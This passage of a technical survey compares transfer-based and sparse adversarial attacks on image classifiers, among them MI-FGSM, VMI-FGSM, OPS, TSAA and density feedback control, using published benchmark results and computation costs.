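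Their remedy prevents each entry's step size from increasing, and they report better transfer and more stable results. Their proof that the attack converges assumes that the loss is concave within the limit, which conflicts with the many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found with PGD. The proof also covers convergence only on the surrogate, where I-FGSM already succeeds, so it does not directly show that the attack works on the victim.

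### Averaging gradients over nearby points

Momentum averages gradients over the attack's steps so far, but an attack can also average them over points around the current image. VMI-FGSM samples random points nearby, subtracts the current gradient from their average gradient, and adds the difference to the current gradient as a correction. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the current gradient cancels out, leaving the neighbourhood average.

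Suppose an entry's gradient is −0.4 at the current image but +0.2, +0.3, +0.1 and +0.2 at four nearby points. I-FGSM would lower the entry. Ignoring momentum, VMI-FGSM would raise it, because the four nearby gradients average +0.2. The −0.4 may come from a narrow feature of the surrogate's loss that another network doesn't share. A slope that persists over a wider area is more likely to exist in both networks.

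*Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum* (2021) describes EMI-FGSM, a variant that samples along the direction of the previous gradient instead of at random. Other attacks search for flat peaks, where the loss stays high across a neighbourhood. One of them, MEF, had the best average of the gradient-based attacks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

### Transforming the input

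An attack can also alter the picture before computing the gradient. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) writes the aim as maximising the expected loss over random transformations T:

max over δ of E[ L( f(T(x + δ)), y ) ], with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The Diverse Inputs Method (DIM) randomly resizes the image at each step and pads it back to a fixed size. This keeps changing how the pixels line up with the surrogate model's filters, so the attack gains little from a perturbation that works only when every pixel is aligned. DIM needs only one transformed copy per step because momentum carries earlier gradients forward.

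Later attacks use several transformed copies of the image at each step. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025), for instance, averages the loss over the copies and then makes an ordinary MI-FGSM update. The most successful attack of this kind in the benchmark is OPS, which Guo, Liu and colleagues introduced in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (2025). It combines transformations with random perturbations of the image. Adding a transformation before a network changes the function from images to scores, so each transformation in effect gives the attacker another surrogate without any training.

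### Changing the loss

Cross-entropy depends on the surrogate's final scores, which its last layers compute in a way specific to that model. Some attacks instead target a middle layer, whose features respond to parts and textures that other networks may also use. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA) masks random parts of several copies of the image and averages the gradients with respect to the middle-layer features. It uses these averages as weights and perturbs the image to reduce the weighted sum of the features. A feature that keeps a large weight across many masked copies probably belongs to the object rather than to a quirk of one image.

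The choice of weights strongly affects transfer. BFA, a later attack, computes them from the intermediate images of an iterated attack and treats features that support the correct label differently from those that count against it. BFA uses the same general loss as the earlier attack but transfers much better in the benchmark.

### Using several surrogates

An attack on several surrogates has to combine their outputs into one loss. Dong and colleagues compared averaging the raw scores, the predicted probabilities and the losses. With Inception v3 as the victim and the other three networks as surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded on 87.9% of pictures with averaged scores, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses. The best single surrogate gave 69.8%. Averaging the scores also worked best against the other three victims. Dong and colleagues used this method with MI-FGSM to win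 both the untargeted and targeted attack contests at NIPS 2017.

Altering a single surrogate takes less computation. The Skip Gradient Method increases the share of the gradient that flows through a residual network's shortcut connections. DRA retrains the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of the training data more closely.

### Training a generator

All the attacks above run a new search for each picture, but a trained generator can perturb new pictures without one. LTP trains its generator to push the surrogate's middle-layer features as far as possible from those of the clean picture, and needs the surrogate only during this training. Because the generator's raw output has no size limit, the attack then projects it to within the ℓ∞ limit.

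### Results from a ResNet-50 surrogate

Wang and colleagues tested these attacks on the same 1,000 pictures and under the same limit of 16/255, with ten steps for iterated attacks. The surrogate was the ResNet-50, except in the ensemble tests. The seven undefended victim models were three convolutional networks (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3) and four vision transformers (including the original design, ViT), which process a picture as a set of patches.

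Wang and colleagues also include the surrogate and five defences in their published averages. Including the surrogate inflates the average of any attack that overfits to it. The published averages for I-FGSM and FGSM are close, at 27.7% and 30.3%, but excluding the surrogate lowers them to 21.7% and 28.7%. The last column below averages only the seven undefended victims.

| Attack | What it changes | VGG-16 | ViT | Seven undefended victims |
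|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | – | 36.5% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| FGSM | One full-size step | 54.6% | 11.9% | 28.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum | 57.9% | 14.5% | 34.3% |
| FIA | Loss | 71.2% | 12.6% | 39.4% |
| DIM | Input | 71.0% | 27.5% | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | Averages nearby gradients | 70.8% | 31.9% | 54.6% |
| BFA | Loss | 94.1% | 52.7% | 80.7% |
| LTP | Trains a generator | 99.8% | 53.5% | 87.5% |
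| OPS | Input | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.5% |

These rates include images that the victim model would have mislabelled anyway, so some of I-FGSM's 7.5% on ViT may be ordinary errors. This affects weak attacks most and makes little difference to the gap between I-FGSM and OPS.

With a ResNet-50 surrogate, the better attacks all come close to 100% success on VGG-16, but their results differ much more on ViT. LTP slightly beat OPS on VGG-16 but trailed it by 37 points on ViT. The next best attack on ViT after OPS was DRA, which requires retraining the surrogate and reached 75.3%. Guo and colleagues had already claimed that OPS was well ahead of earlier attacks, and this benchmark independently supports its success rates.

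The benchmark's ensemble tests used ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception v3 together as surrogates. The basic ensemble's published average of 66.8% includes its results on these four networks. The attack had direct access to them and fooled each at least 99.4% of the time. On the four transformers alone, it averaged 54.4%, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM using only ResNet-50. Using four surrogates helps, but OPS averaged 94.8% on the same transformers with just one.

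### Transfer to a chosen label

Making an unseen network give one particular wrong label is much harder. For these tests, Wang and colleagues ran the iterated attacks for 300 steps. OPS succeeded on 19.7% of pictures on VGG-16 and 13.0% on ViT. L2T, an untargeted method that learns which transformations to combine at each step, succeeded on 80.5% and 41.5%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that input transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted attacks, and they call Everywhere Attack, one of the targeted methods, the state of the art. Their table doesn't support this for undefended networks. L2T beat Everywhere Attack on all seven victim models, by 64.2% to 80.5% on VGG-16 and by 23.0% to 41.5% on ViT.

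### Newer attacks that lose to older ones

The benchmark also shows that newer attacks don't always transfer better. AI-FGTM (2022) and AdaMSI-FGM (2024) averaged 31.5% and 37.7% on the seven undefended victims, compared with 54.6% for VMI-FGSM (2021). Wang and colleagues attribute this to unfair comparisons in earlier papers, some of which left out strong baselines or compared input transformations only with gradient-based attacks.

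Comparing AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM with VMI-FGSM is also unfair, because VMI-FGSM does much more computation per step. The first two mainly change how the attack uses each gradient, so MI-FGSM is the better baseline for them. AdaMSI-FGM improves on MI-FGSM slightly, at 37.7% against 34.3%, while AI-FGTM does worse. MaskBlock (2025) adds up gradients from several masked copies of the picture, yet it averaged 39.9%, well below the 50.9% that DIM (2019) reaches with one copy per step. Xiaosen Wang, the benchmark's first author, is also one of the two designers of VMI-FGSM.

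Smaller choices can also bias a comparison. Some papers test adversarial examples as floating-point numbers, but an attacker would usually have to save them as image files, which rounds the perturbation. Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images before testing them. They also recommend the newer pretrained ResNet weights in torchvision, a standard software library, because stronger data augmentation has made those networks harder to fool.

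### Gradient passes and running time

Attacks that all run for ten steps can require very different amounts of computation. With one surrogate, MI-FGSM computes one gradient per step, or 10 per image. An attack that averages gradients over 20 copies of the image at each step computes about 200.

In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) timed several attacks on 1,000 images, using ten steps, four surrogates and the number of copies from each attack's original paper. The table lists these times beside the average success rates from Wang and colleagues' benchmark, which used one surrogate. SIM averages gradients over copies of the picture at different brightness scales, SSM randomly changes the picture's frequencies, and PGN searches for flat peaks in the loss.

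| Attack | Gradients per image, one surrogate | Minutes, four surrogates | Success on seven undefended victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 5.4 | 34.3% |
| DIM | 10 | 5.5 | 50.9% |
| SIM | 50 | 27.3 | 48.5% |
| VMI-FGSM | 210 | 113.7 | 54.6% |
| SSM | 200 | 113.0 | 75.6% |
| PGN | About 400 | 193.9 | 75.7% |

The count for VMI-FGSM assumes one gradient at the current image and 20 at nearby points. PGN also uses 20 samples, but it estimates how the gradient changes around each one, which takes two gradients per sample. The running times fit these counts fairly well, with VMI-FGSM taking 21 times as long as MI-FGSM and PGN taking 36 times as long.

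More computation doesn't reliably improve transfer. DIM takes almost the same computation as MI-FGSM and raises the average by 16.6 points. VMI-FGSM adds only another 3.7 points with about 20 times the computation, while SSM, with a similar amount, adds nearly 25. Yang and colleagues got similar results with four surrogates. On four undefended victims, DIM averaged 71% and VMI-FGSM 70%, while SSM and PGN both reached 84%.

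Running I-FGSM for 200 steps wouldn't give an attacker the same benefit, because its adversarial examples transfer less well with more steps. Random restarts don't help much either, because a transfer attacker can't see which restart fools the victim model.

Wang and colleagues don't report computation in their tables, and they call for future papers to include it. OPS also accumulates gradients over multiple transformed images at each step. Guo and colleagues say it needs less computation than earlier methods and succeeds more often, but the benchmark checked only its success. LTP is hard to place in the table because its computation per image includes a share of the generator's training, which depends on how many images the generator is used to attack.

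Even the most compute-intensive transfer attacks need far less computation than the sparse attacks described earlier. PGN computes 400 gradients, which takes 800 passes through one surrogate, while a full run of Sparse-PGD with 10,000 iterations takes 20,000 passes.

### The cost of many surrogates

Each surrogate adds a forward and a backward pass to every step and takes up memory, so most ensemble attacks use fewer than five surrogates. Yang and colleagues found that attacking 20 pretrained convolutional networks at every step took five times the computing time and memory of attacking four.

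Their Selective Ensemble Attack (SEA) avoids most of this overhead by drawing a new random set of four networks at each step. Each network has a 4 in 20 chance of being drawn, so ten steps use an average of 20 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 17.9, different networks. Momentum carries the gradients from earlier sets into later steps. The table gives their results with MI-FGSM on ViT-Base, a transformer unlike any of the surrogates, and the average over four undefended victims.

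| Surrogates at each step | ViT-Base | Four undefended victims |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 54.7% | 72% |
| A random 4 of 20 | 77.3% | 88% |
| All 20 | 85.5% | 93% |

Random selection closed about three quarters of the gap between using 4 and 20 surrogates. It took 5.9 minutes for 1,000 images, compared with 5.4 for a fixed set of four. In a smaller experiment with four networks available, rotating three of them per step matched the average success of using all four every time.

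The saving is mainly in gradient computations. The attacker still has to find and store 20 networks, which fill about a fifth of the memory on a 24 GB graphics card. Loading them only when needed frees this memory, but Yang and colleagues estimate that it adds about 133 seconds to a ten-step run. They also found that attack success rose more slowly as the pool grew beyond 20 networks.

The four more elaborate ensemble methods compared with SEA adjust how they combine the surrogates' gradients but use the same four networks throughout. The strongest of these, SMER, reached 65.3% on ViT-Base in 92.9 minutes, while SEA reached 77.3% in 5.9 minutes. SEA could draw on 20 networks, so the comparison mostly shows the value of a larger pool.

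Rotation helps less when each step already averages over many copies. It raised PGN's success rate on ViT-Base by 4.9 points, from 87.4% to 92.3%, compared with 22.6 points for MI-FGSM. PGN with four fixed surrogates beat MI-FGSM with rotation by about 10 points, but it took 193.9 minutes, roughly 33 times as long.

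## Training a generator to make sparse perturbations that transfer: TSAA

Most of the sparse attacks described earlier need the victim's gradients or many queries. An attacker with neither could run a sparse attack on a surrogate, but the resulting images rarely fool another model. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, tested this transfer with PGD0, both versions of Sparse-PGD, SparseFool and GreedyFool. They used a ResNet-50 surrogate, limited each colour change to 10 levels out of 255 and let the attacks change about 10% to 13% of the pixels. All five attacks fooled the surrogate on at least 99.95% of images. Their average success rates ranged from 13.67% to 20.27% on five other convolutional networks, and none averaged more than 6.93% on five vision transformers. The highest rate on any one victim was 33%, on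 Wide ResNet-50, whose design is close to the surrogate's.

In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) attribute this to overfitting, as Dong and colleagues did for I-FGSM. Sparse attacks usually fit each perturbation to the surrogate's gradients at one image. He and colleagues instead train a generator. Because it uses the same weights to perturb every training image, it is less able to exploit behavior specific to the surrogate around any one of them. They named the attack TSAA after the paper's title and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2022.

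### One encoder and two decoders

Like Sparse-PGD, TSAA multiplies a set of proposed colour changes r by a mask m:

δ = r ⊙ m

*Sparse Adversarial Attack via Perturbation Factorization* (2020) had already split perturbations into magnitudes and selection factors, but it solved a new optimisation problem for each image. TSAA trains one network to produce both parts for any image.

The network starts with an encoder, which shrinks the image through three convolutions and passes the result through six residual blocks. Two decoders, which differ in structure only in their last layer, then enlarge the encoder's output to the size of the image. The colour decoder has three output channels, and the attack multiplies its output by the limit ε so that no colour value can change by more than ε. The mask decoder has one output channel, which gives each pixel a value ϱ between 0 and 1. The finished attack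 changes only the pixels whose ϱ is above 0.5.

### Rounding the mask at random

Rounding ϱ to 0 or 1 has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, the same problem that top-k selection causes in Sparse-PGD. During training, TSAA therefore rounds ϱ at each pixel with probability 0.5 and otherwise uses the unrounded value. Gradients reach the mask decoder only through the unrounded pixels.

Suppose the mask decoder gives a pixel the value 0.6 and the colour decoder outputs an increase of 100 levels for the pixel's red channel. If TSAA rounds the 0.6 up to 1, red rises by the full 100 levels, as in the finished attack, but the adversarial loss provides no gradient for the mask value. If TSAA leaves the 0.6 unrounded, red rises by only 60 levels, but the gradient shows whether a higher or lower mask value would help fool the surrogate. The generator therefore trains on images that partly resemble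 the final ones and still gets useful gradients for the mask.

Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_adv + λₛ · ‖m‖₁ + λ_q · ‖ϱ − m‖₂

**The adversarial loss** L_adv is the margin between the surrogate's score for the correct label and its highest other score, with a floor of zero. As in σ-zero, the loss stays at zero while the surrogate's label is wrong.

**The sparsity loss** ‖m‖₁ adds up the mask values. With λₛ = 0.0001, a setting from the experiments below, 10,000 changed pixels add as much to the total loss as one point of the margin. The generator uses the same weights for all images, so training may reduce the total loss by letting the attack fail on images that would need very many changed pixels.

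**The quantisation loss** ‖ϱ − m‖₂ is the distance between the mask values before and after the random rounding. It pushes a value of 0.6 towards 1 and a value of 0.4 towards 0, so that the mask changes little when every pixel is rounded in the finished attack.

He et al. tested these choices with an Inception v3 surrogate and let colours change by any amount within the valid range. The straight-through estimator in the table below is a common alternative from work on networks with binary weights. It rounds every value but computes the gradient as if it had not rounded them.

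| Version of TSAA | Density | Success on Inception v3 (surrogate) | Success on ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% |
| No rounding during training | 0.47% | 19.92% | 29.06% |
| Straight-through estimator | 3.26% | 39.30% | 50.06% |
| No quantisation loss | 0.93% | 53.04% | 51.94% |

Leaving out the rounding during training weakened the attack most. It cut success on the surrogate by two thirds at almost the same density, so the problem wasn't limited to transfer. Presumably the generator had learned to depend on intermediate mask values, which the finished attack then rounded away.

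### Why the penalty falls on the mask

A simpler design would use one decoder to output the whole perturbation δ, with an ℓ1 penalty on δ. He et al. built this version, and it changed 82.88% of the pixels.

The ℓ1 penalty on δ grows with the total distance that the entries move. Changing one entry by 100 levels adds the same penalty as changing 100 entries by one level each, so the penalty does little to make the generator concentrate the change in a few entries. It pulls all the changes towards zero, but few of them reach exactly zero, as also happens when σ-zero runs without its threshold. SparseFool also minimises an ℓ1 norm, but its results are sparse because it changes one entry at a time and leaves the rest untouched.

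A penalty on the mask counts each selected pixel equally, however much its colour changes. Changing one pixel by 100 levels adds 1 to the penalty, while changing 100 pixels by one level each adds 100. Training therefore favours fooling the surrogate with large changes to a few pixels. Rounding sets every mask value up to 0.5 to exactly zero, so unselected pixels stay unchanged.

The single-decoder version lacked both the mask and the rounding, so the 82.88% doesn't separate their effects. Rounding the small entries of a finished dense perturbation to zero would also make it sparse, but He and colleagues expect the result would usually fail to fool the model.

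### Results with an Inception v3 surrogate

He and colleagues trained the generators on the whole ImageNet training set and tested them on 5,000 validation images. They say that they selected these images randomly and that every network labelled more than 90% of them correctly. VGG-16's accuracy on ImageNet is normally a little over 70%, so they probably filtered the sample.

SparseFool and GreedyFool normally stop once the surrogate gives a wrong label. To bring their density close to TSAA's, He and colleagues raised the settings that push the image further past the decision boundary. This matters a lot for a fair comparison. With its default settings and the full colour range, GreedyFool changed 0.11% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50 on 2.16% of images. With the higher setting, it changed 0.67% and fooled ResNet-50 on 15.09%.

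| Attack and colour limit | Density | Inception v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0, 10 levels | 14.54% | 97.89% | 9.70% | 12.73% | 8.16% |
| SparseFool, 10 levels | 12.56% | 100% | 7.99% | 12.63% | 11.40% |
| GreedyFool, 10 levels | 18.19% | 100% | 10.67% | 11.24% | 6.67% |
| TSAA, 10 levels | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| PGD0, full range | 0.56% | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
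| SparseFool, full range | 0.52% | 100% | 11.76% | 24.50% | 6.96% |
| GreedyFool, full range | 0.67% | 100% | 15.09% | 26.37% | 11.94% |
| TSAA, full range | 0.46% | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

On ResNet-50, TSAA succeeded more than four times as often as PGD0 under the 10-level limit and almost three times as often with the full colour range. The images for Inception v3 are 299×299, so TSAA changed about 12,900 pixels (14.47%) under the 10-level limit and about 411 (0.46%) with the full range. It transferred better with the full range, because it could change each pixel up to 25 times as much.

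PGD0 could probably have done better with the full range. In a matching test on ResNet-50, it fooled the surrogate on 75.74% of images by changing 0.60% of the pixels, or about 300. In the *Sparse-RS* tests described earlier, it did about as well on a ResNet-50 by changing only 50 pixels. But better tuning seems unlikely to make PGD0 transfer as well as TSAA, since SparseFool and GreedyFool fooled the surrogate every time and still did much worse than TSAA on the other networks.

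With the full range, TSAA fooled all but one of the networks more often than it fooled the surrogate used to train it, which is the reverse of what overfitting would produce. Part of the explanation may be that the generator adds a similar pattern to many images. *Transferable Structural Sparse Adversarial Attack Via Exact Group Sparsity Training* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents a newer attack that builds on TSAA, and its supplementary materials chart the labels that four networks gave to TSAA's images under the 10-level limit. The most common label on all four networks was "spider web" when the surrogate was Inception v3 and "jigsaw puzzle" when it was ResNet-50. Both have a strong repeating texture, which different networks may well recognise in similar ways.

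### Where TSAA does no better

TSAA's advantage disappeared when the attack transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3. With the full colour range, it succeeded on 25.90% of images, compared with 20.54% for PGD0, 27.18% for SparseFool and 29.12% for GreedyFool, the last two at slightly higher densities. Under the 10-level limit, TSAA had the lowest success rate of the four, 9.20% compared with 11.38% for PGD0. The same generators did far better on the other victim models. With the full range, TSAA fooled VGG-16 on 85.96% of images and DenseNet-161 on 60.18%, compared with 43.50% and 16.72% for PGD0.

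He and colleagues suggest that image size may be the reason, because ResNet-50 takes 224×224 images and Inception v3 takes 299×299. Size can't be the only reason, since TSAA transferred well from Inception v3 to ResNet-50. The location of the changed pixels may also matter. Ming and colleagues note that the generator trained on ResNet-50 puts its changes near the edges of the image. Their own attack steers the mask towards regions that the surrogate uses for its classification. At the same density and with the full colour range, its success rate when transferring from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 was 41.62%, compared with 25.90% for TSAA. Ming and colleagues also changed the training schedule and one of the losses, so location may not explain all of the gain.

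Transfer to a chosen label mostly failed. He et al. tried two target labels, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and the full colour range allowed. For "vulture", TSAA succeeded on 34.28% of images on the surrogate but on at most 0.40% on any other network. For "bubble", it reached 10.38% on ResNet-50, 9.08% on VGG-16 and 3.66% on DenseNet-161. GreedyFool produced "bubble" on 99.90% of images on the surrogate but on at most 0.16% on any other network. PGD0 never produced that label on the surrogate but did on 6.50% of images on VGG-16. Some networks may tend to classify images with scattered bright pixels as "bubble", so the "vulture" results are probably a better guide to how hard targeted transfer is.

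TSAA is also a weak white-box attack. In every test, SparseFool and GreedyFool fooled the surrogate on almost all images, while TSAA succeeded on 61% to 88%. PGD0 was clearly stronger than TSAA on the surrogate under the 10-level limit, but slightly weaker with the full range, at 56.50% against 61.24% on Inception v3. A tester who used only TSAA at 0.46% density would measure 39% robust accuracy for the undefended Inception v3, even though SparseFool could fool it on every image at a similar density.

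### One generator for each image

A perturbation might fail on another model because it is too weak, so poor transfer alone doesn't prove that an attack has overfitted. He et al. therefore tested for overfitting more directly. They kept TSAA's architecture but trained a separate generator for each test image, using only that image. The perturbations had a density of 0.47%, almost the same as TSAA's 0.46%.

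| Attack, full colour range | Inception v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 56.50% | 21.95% | 23.60% | 9.69% |
| One generator per image | 87.07% | 43.97% | 65.52% | 23.28% |
| One generator for all images | 61.24% | 63.76% | 85.94% | 46.22% |

Training a separate generator on each image raised success on the surrogate by 26 points and lowered it on each of the other networks by 20 to 23, as would be expected if these generators overfit. This is the paper's best evidence that training on many images helps transfer, since the architecture and density hardly differ between the two setups.

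It also shows that the data account for only part of TSAA's lead over PGD0. A generator trained on one image uses no more data than PGD0, yet it fooled ResNet-50 twice as often, so the rest of the design must help too. Separate generators achieved about half of TSAA's 42-point lead on ResNet-50, about two thirds of its lead on VGG-16 and a bit over a third on DenseNet-161. They may do better because a convolutional network tends to produce regular patterns, while PGD0 picks each pixel on its own. Ming and colleagues describe the perturbations that transfer well as continuous and fairly structured, and they suspect that vision transformers resist them because cutting an image into patches breaks up that structure. The full-range TSAA generator trained on Inception v3 averaged only 16.40% on the four transformers they tried, although GreedyFool averaged 1.44%.

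### How many pixels a dense generator can spare

He and colleagues also compared TSAA with two generators that make dense perturbations, Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP) and an attack they call cross-domain perturbations. All three used the Inception v3 surrogate and the 10-level limit. Raising λₛ makes TSAA's perturbations sparser.

| Generator | Density | Inception v3 (surrogate) | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-161 |
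|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-domain perturbations | 99.91% | 98.10% | 88.96% | 95.86% | 83.76% |
| GAP | 98.98% | 91.62% | 82.42% | 86.26% | 72.14% |
| TSAA, λₛ = 0.000005 | 39.26% | 99.06% | 86.84% | 90.54% | 76.82% |
| TSAA, λₛ = 0.00001 | 27.54% | 97.82% | 70.90% | 75.82% | 54.34% |
| TSAA, λₛ = 0.0001 | 14.47% | 87.72% | 45.32% | 50.38% | 28.98% |
| TSAA, λₛ = 0.0002 | 7.98% | 71.36% | 32.82% | 36.00% | 20.60% |

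At 39.26% density, TSAA left about 60% of the pixels unchanged. It trailed the better dense attack by 2.1 points on ResNet-50, 5.3 on VGG-16 and 6.9 on DenseNet-161. He et al. conclude that many of the changes in a dense perturbation are redundant, and that a sparse perturbation can transfer as well as a dense one once those are removed.

The figures support the point about redundancy better than the claim about sparse attacks. An attack that changes 39% of a 299×299 image changes about 35,000 pixels, which is sparse only compared with an attack that changes every pixel. Transfer to ResNet-50 fell by 16 points when the share of changed pixels dropped from 39% to 28%, and by another 26 points when it dropped to 14%. Most of the changes TSAA made at 39% were evidently useful, at least when no colour value could change by more than 10 levels.

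TSAA learned to make sparse perturbations from the start, rather than removing pixels from a finished dense one, so it may have found a different pattern from that of the dense generators. At 39% density it beat GAP on all four networks, an advantage that must come from differences in the generators or their training other than the number of pixels perturbed.

### Six milliseconds per image, after training

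TSAA took 0.006 seconds to perturb an image, while PGD0 took 62.19 seconds with the Inception v3 surrogate, about 10,000 times as long, and 18.62 seconds with ResNet-50. The speedup claimed in the paper's abstract is smaller, at 700 times over optimisation-based attacks in general. Ming and colleagues repeated the timing on a V100 graphics card and got similar figures for Inception v3, 0.0057 seconds for TSAA and 55.18 for PGD0.

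In the GreedyFool tests, however, PGD0 took only 3.2 seconds per image on Inception v3. TSAA, which needs just one forward pass, would still be about 500 times as fast.

All these figures leave out training, and He and colleagues don't report how long it took. The amount of computation can be estimated from Song and Jung, who trained their generators, including a version of TSAA, for 15 passes over the roughly 1.28 million images in the ImageNet training set. That takes about 19 million gradient computations through the surrogate, plus the work in the generator itself. Song and Jung ran PGD0 for up to 500 steps per image, so the same number of gradients would have been enough to attack about 38,000 images with PGD0.

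The number of images needed before TSAA saves time depends heavily on which reported PGD0 time one uses. If training took 100 hours, TSAA would save time after about 5,800 images if PGD0 takes 62 seconds per image, but only after about 113,000 if it takes 3.2 seconds. A tester with 1,000 images would do better to run PGD0, especially if the model's gradients are available.

The surrogate, the colour limit and any target label are also fixed during training, so changing one of them means training a new generator, whereas PGD0 needs only a new setting. The density is even harder to change, because TSAA has no pixel limit. The attacker picks λₛ, trains the generator and only then finds out how many pixels it changes. Song and Jung point out that reaching a particular density can take several training runs. Even then, the density is only an average over many images, and the generator may change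 far more pixels in some of them than in others.

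## Retesting sparse transfer under a strict pixel limit: density feedback control

TSAA's sparsity weight controls density only indirectly, so Song and Jung propose correcting the weight during training. They tested this on TSAA and two newer attacks that build on it.

### Two successors of TSAA

EGS-TSSA, the attack that Ming and colleagues presented at CVPR in 2024, keeps TSAA's encoder and two decoders but restricts where the changes can go. It divides the image into square blocks, 8 pixels wide for a ResNet-50 surrogate, scores each block by how much its features contribute to the surrogate's classification, and steers the changes into the top 60% of blocks. Training has two stages, and only the second includes the sparsity loss. When Ming and colleagues applied it from the start, it outweighed the adversarial loss and left the mask empty. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a limit of 10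 colour levels, EGS-TSSA transferred better than TSAA to VGG-16 and Inception v3 but worse to DenseNet-161. Ming and colleagues think the new pattern of changes suits VGG-16 better than DenseNet-161.

Gradient perturbation guidance (GPG) is a 2026 attack by Jiang and colleagues that uses PGD to help train the generator. According to Song and Jung, it encourages the colour decoder's output to resemble perturbations that PGD produces for particular classes. As with TSAA, the attacker must find a suitable sparsity weight by trial and error. GPG's training ends with a fine-tuning stage that uses a new weight.

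### Correcting the weight after each epoch

Density feedback control, Song and Jung's method, changes only the sparsity weight λ and leaves the generator and its losses as they were. An epoch is one pass through the training images. At the end of epoch t, the method takes the average density Dₜ of the perturbations from that epoch and compares it with the target D*. Without momentum, the rule is:

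eₜ = (Dₜ − D*) / D*

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + κ · eₜ)

The gain κ sets the size of the corrections. Suppose the target is 10%, the generator changed 18% of the pixels, κ is 0.0001 and λ is 0.0003. The error is 0.8, so λ rises to 0.00038, which increases the penalty on each changed pixel in the next epoch. If the density then drops to 5%, the error is −0.5 and λ falls to 0.00033. Measuring the density adds almost no computation, because training already computes the masks.

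With a target of 10%, the error can reach 9 when the generator changes every pixel but can't fall below −1. So the weight rises quickly when the density is far too high and falls slowly when the density is too low.

The main tests also used momentum, which carries over half of the previous correction. In the example, if the density landed exactly on 10% after the first correction, λ would still rise by another 0.00004. This can push the density past the target. With GPG, the density fell to 4.2% in epoch 6 before recovering, and ended at 10.8%. Momentum doesn't seem to have helped, since without it the density never fell below 8.1% from epoch 6 onwards and ended at 10.2%, with almost the same transfer success.

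All three attacks ended within one percentage point of the target after a single training run, though TSAA needed some manual adjustment first. Its density dropped to zero after the initial epochs, which had no sparsity loss, when the starting weight was 0.0001, so Song and Jung halved the weight. That also cut the gain, κ, to a tenth, because their rule sets κ by rounding the starting weight down to a power of ten.

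### Transfer from ResNet-50 at 10% to 13% density

Song and Jung ran the same transfer test on the generators as on the gradient attacks described earlier, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and colour changes of at most 10 levels. For each victim, they counted only the images it had labelled correctly. They used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images for the generators but a random 5,000 for the gradient attacks.

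| Attack | Density | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Five convolutional victims | Five transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | 10.00% | 100.00% | 18.78% | 6.85% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 9.99% | 99.95% | 20.27% | 6.93% |
| TSAA | 10.86% | 75.41% | 25.23% | 7.48% |
| TSAA with feedback | 9.99% | 84.63% | 40.83% | 12.65% |
| EGS-TSSA | 10.22% | 76.81% | 29.24% | 8.87% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 10.89% | 87.54% | 29.54% | 8.47% |
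| GPG | 11.69% | 80.67% | 32.99% | 9.08% |
| GPG with feedback | 10.82% | 83.12% | 42.09% | 13.45% |

Feedback greatly increased the average success of TSAA and GPG, even though both changed fewer pixels than before, but the gains were very uneven. TSAA's success rose from 28.71% to 59.13% on DenseNet-161 and from 32.30% to 75.33% on Wide ResNet-50. These two victims account for about 94% of its average gain on convolutional networks. It did slightly worse on VGG-16 and Inception v3. Without Wide ResNet-50, the victim most like the surrogate, TSAA's average success on the other four rose from 23.5% to 32.2%, a gain of about 9 points instead of 16.

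Transfer to transformers remained poor. GPG with feedback had the best average, 13.45%, and its results ranged from 23.58% on TNT-Small to 7.49% on Swin-Tiny. Unprojected Sparse-PGD did about as well on Swin-Tiny, at 7.57%.

The table may also understate how well Sparse-PGD transfers, since the attack normally stops as soon as the surrogate mislabels the image. Song and Jung raised the settings that push SparseFool and GreedyFool past the decision boundary, but otherwise kept the official code's defaults. If Sparse-PGD stopped early in their test, running all 500 steps might have improved its transfer.

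### When every image must stay within 10%

An average density of 10% lets the generator change 5% of the pixels in one image and 15% in another. PGD0 and Sparse-PGD can't do this because they enforce their pixel limit on each image separately. To compare the attacks fairly, Song and Jung rescored the results under per-image limits, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the victim and kept that image within the limit.

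The table shows success averaged over all ten victims. The first column gives the results from the previous test, where the generators had to meet only an average density.

| Attack | No per-image limit | 10% | 11% | 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD0 | – | 12.82% | 13.12% | 13.65% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | – | 13.60% | 14.25% | 14.81% |
| TSAA | 16.36% | 6.41% | 8.94% | 11.41% |
| TSAA with feedback | 26.74% | 15.72% | 19.25% | 22.19% |
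| EGS-TSSA | 19.06% | 9.48% | 11.57% | 13.43% |
| EGS-TSSA with feedback | 19.01% | 8.96% | 11.16% | 13.30% |
| GPG | 21.03% | 7.95% | 10.81% | 13.51% |
| GPG with feedback | 27.76% | 13.74% | 16.82% | 19.63% |

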